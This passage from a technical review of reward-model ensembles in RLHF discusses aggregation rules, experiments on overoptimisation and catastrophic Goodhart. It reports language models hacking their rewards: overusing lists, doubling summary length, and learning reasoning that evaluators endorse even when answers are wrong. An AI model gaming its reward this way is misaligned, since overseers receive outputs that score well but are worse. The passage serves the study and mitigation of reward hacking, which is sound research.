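For large τ, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. This is Coste and colleagues' third rule with a multiplier of 1/(2τ). The approximation is exact if the rewards have a normal distribution. Here it works well when τ is 10, but when τ is 0.5 it gives −4.96, which is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which would lower the result to −5.6.

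They nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because estimates of the higher-order terms are unreliable. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 200 members.

Hahami and colleagues' choice of multiplier also depends on using the same τ for the adversary and for the language model's KL penalty, which they do for simplicity while acknowledging that the two could differ. This matters in practice because Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their experiments, which would imply a variance multiplier of 50, whereas a multiplier of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. With τ at 0.01, the exact formula gives −3.98 in the example, which is almost the minimum. Hahami and colleagues explain what the existing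 rules assume, but they ran no experiments, so they haven't shown that using a single τ for both purposes improves results.

### Why a Bayesian calculation can favour uncertain answers

Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward with the opposite attitude to uncertainty. They shift the rewards so that the highest possible value is 0, and treat exp(r/τ) as the probability that an answer is optimal. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward gives

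τ log E_p[exp(r/τ)]

as the effective reward. It is never below the mean, because the exponential gives more weight to the high possibilities. In the example, it is 1.05 when τ is 10 and 1.89 when τ is 0.5.

If a reward's distribution is symmetric, the optimistic value is as far above the mean as the pessimistic value is below it. For a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and τ set to 0.5, the two values are 2 and 0. The distribution in the earlier example is lopsided, so its two values aren't exactly the same distance from the mean.

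The choice of formula can change which answer the language model is more likely to give. Suppose it can also give a safe answer that all ten members score 0.5, and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With τ at 0.5, training on the mean makes the disputed answer 1.8 times as likely as the safe one. The optimistic formula raises that ratio to 16, while the pessimistic formula makes the safe answer about 1,600 times as likely as the disputed one.

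The theorem about mean rewards still holds with a KL penalty because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so the optimistic result doesn't contradict it. Averaging the RLHF objective over a posterior is therefore equivalent to using the mean reward, while averaging exp(r/τ) solves a different problem.

### The first experiments

Testing these rules requires some measure of true quality. Following Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labelled pairs. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree.

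In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised with noisy labels, probably because one member's very high score can raise the average.

Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning, where the two pessimistic rules reduced it but needed a small KL penalty (τ = 0.01) to remove it entirely. A single reward model needed a τ of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. These are good results for ensembles, but the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when human judgements have a consistent bias.

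Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and varied the reward models more thoroughly. At each model size, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But given 16 answers to a summarisation or assistant prompt, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

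An ensemble of models with different pretraining seeds therefore had more varied opinions than one whose members shared their pretraining. In best-of-n summarisation with their largest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
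| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The ensembles combined their scores by taking the mean, which usually did about as well as any other rule, while taking the minimum was generally worse. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it could share the ensembles' errors. With a separate language model as the judge, the ensembles still did better than single models, but the results showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

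### When every member is wrong together

Eisenstein and colleagues found that even the more varied ensembles encouraged several habits. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's score, roughly 50% of the model's answers did. When the reward measured the quality of summaries, they doubled in length and in overlap with the original text. When it measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

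A simple model shows why adding members can't solve this. Suppose every member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1. A single member's error then has a variance of 2. Averaging five members lowers the variance to 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and averaging infinitely many lowers it only to 1. If we choose the best of 16 equally good answers, we overrate the winner on average by 2.5 with one member, 1.9 with five and 1.8 with infinitely many. The members' scores differ only because of the individual parts, so subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove the shared error.

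*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a learned reward is close to the true one on the starting model's answers, the gains from training carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to explain why averaging several reward models helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), also a theoretical paper, focuses on the errors that remain. Judges with related data, architectures and preference labels can share the errors that get exploited during optimisation, and an equally weighted ensemble is most vulnerable when all its members err in the same direction.

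Disagreement is therefore better evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If two members rank a pair of answers differently, at least one is wrong, but their agreement is reassuring only if they would probably have made different mistakes. Gaps in the data and random labelling errors tend to affect members differently, which fits the large gains that Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels. A bias shared by the annotators affects every member in the same way. More comparisons from the same people would make the ensemble more confident without correcting that bias, just as a posterior can concentrate on a false reward.

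Agreement among the reward models is also less informative about answers unlike any in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model moves into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The human comparisons showed no preference for lists, which supports this explanation. Comparing the reward models' scores didn't reveal the change, but comparing the trained model's answers with the original data would have.

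*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several language models judge the answers. The researchers trained a model on a kind of average of the evaluators' judgements instead of a single evaluator's judgement. The reward became smoother, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the group's reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong.

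### Using uncertainty to keep several answers

Some newer methods use the distribution in other ways. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a language model to produce a varied set of answers instead of avoiding disputed ones. Their method, ROSA, draws n answers and a reward function R, and maximises the average of

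max(R(y₁), R(y₂), …, R(yₙ))

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. One gives 1 to answer A and the other gives 1 to answer B, and all other rewards are 0. Any mixture of A and B has an expected reward of 0.5, so standard training doesn't favor keeping both. If ROSA draws two answers and takes the higher reward, always giving A scores 0.5, while choosing A or B with equal probability scores 0.75. Uncertainty changes the policy here because taking the maximum makes the objective non-linear, so the mean reward no longer determines the best policy.

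GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using a language model with 2 billion parameters and eight simulated judges. Each judge rewarded one target answer, and either six, three or one of them had the correct target. ROSA performed better with the incorrect judges than standard training did, and better than using the minimum of the judges' rewards or their mean minus the standard deviation. It also performed better on unseen competition problems when the model could make several attempts.

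The pessimistic rules were at a serious disadvantage in this test. The table gives the scores a correct answer would receive. An answer that no judge endorses would score 0 under all three rules.

| Correct judges | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.21 |

A single incorrect judge makes the minimum useless. With only three correct judges, subtracting the standard deviation makes a correct answer score worse than one that no judge endorses. Pessimism suits cases where a few judges detect a fault that the others miss, but here the only correct judges could be a minority.

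Keeping several answers helps most if something can later pick out the right one. If the five incorrect judges all favor the same wrong answer, that answer has the higher mean reward, so the ideal policy under standard training would always give it. With n set to 2, ROSA's ideal policy would give the correct answer 37.5% of the time. This helps if the user can check several attempts, but most single answers would still be wrong.

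### Weighting the members by their reliability

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a posterior. Its method, BayesianPRM, scores partial solutions to problems that combine text and images by estimating the probability that continuing from that point will lead to a correct answer. It uses an ensemble of output layers and changes their weights in two steps.

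The first step gives more weight to members that predict the success rate well. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the standard form of Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of a member that predicted 75% by 8.1 relative to one that predicted 50%. A small network learns to predict the weights for new problems, where nobody has observed the success rate. The second step multiplies each weight by exp(−r/τ), as Hahami and colleagues' adversary does, and averages the members' scores with the new weights.

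Qiao and colleagues compared BayesianPRM with a standard reward model on four benchmarks. BayesianPRM's average Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for the standard model. When it was used to choose the best of 16 answers from a language model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy rose modestly, from 54.96% to 56.50%. Removing either of the two steps made the results worse. Training a language model against the same scores would do more to favor answers with mistakenly high scores than choosing among 16 does.

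One reason for the second step is that the training labels often come from a stronger language model than the one in use, so all members learn success rates that are too high for the weaker model. Because the members share this error, it can't be detected from their disagreement, but Qiao and colleagues know its direction and can lower the scores. But the weighted average can't fall below the lowest member's score, and if the members agree exactly, reweighting them changes nothing.

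Better uncertainty estimates also don't guarantee better training. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several uncertainty-aware reward models by their accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. It leaves out language model training to keep the effects of fine-tuning separate from the quality of the estimates. The comparison helps in choosing an estimate, but it doesn't test whether that estimate stays reliable once a language model is trained against it.

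### Why rare, enormous errors are different

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to limit reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They model the learned reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The error distribution is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

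Suppose one in t³ of the starting model's answers scores above t, for any t above 1. A trained model could behave as before in 99% of cases and give answers that score above 1,000 in the rest. This would raise its average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the starting model. If it instead gave answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain would be the same but the divergence would fall to 0.0003. If the starting model's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

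A model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting model. If the extreme scores come from errors, its answers may be no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Such models exist in theory, but training may not produce them. Capping the rewards would prevent the problem.

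Results are better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of 13.35.

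But light-tailed errors aren't enough if they depend on an answer's true quality, as they seem to in practice. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers without error, but its errors on mediocre ones have a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average 0 at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because only they can receive a large positive error. Selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings the average quality back to 0.

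Pessimism can help with a rare, enormous error if only one ensemble member makes it. Suppose nine members score an answer 0 and the tenth scores it 1,000. The mean is 100, but Hahami and colleagues' exact formula, with τ set to 0.5, gives 0.05. The variance rule gives about −90,000, which would make the language model avoid an answer to which nine members gave an ordinary score. If all ten members score the answer 1,000, the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the exact formula all give 1,000.
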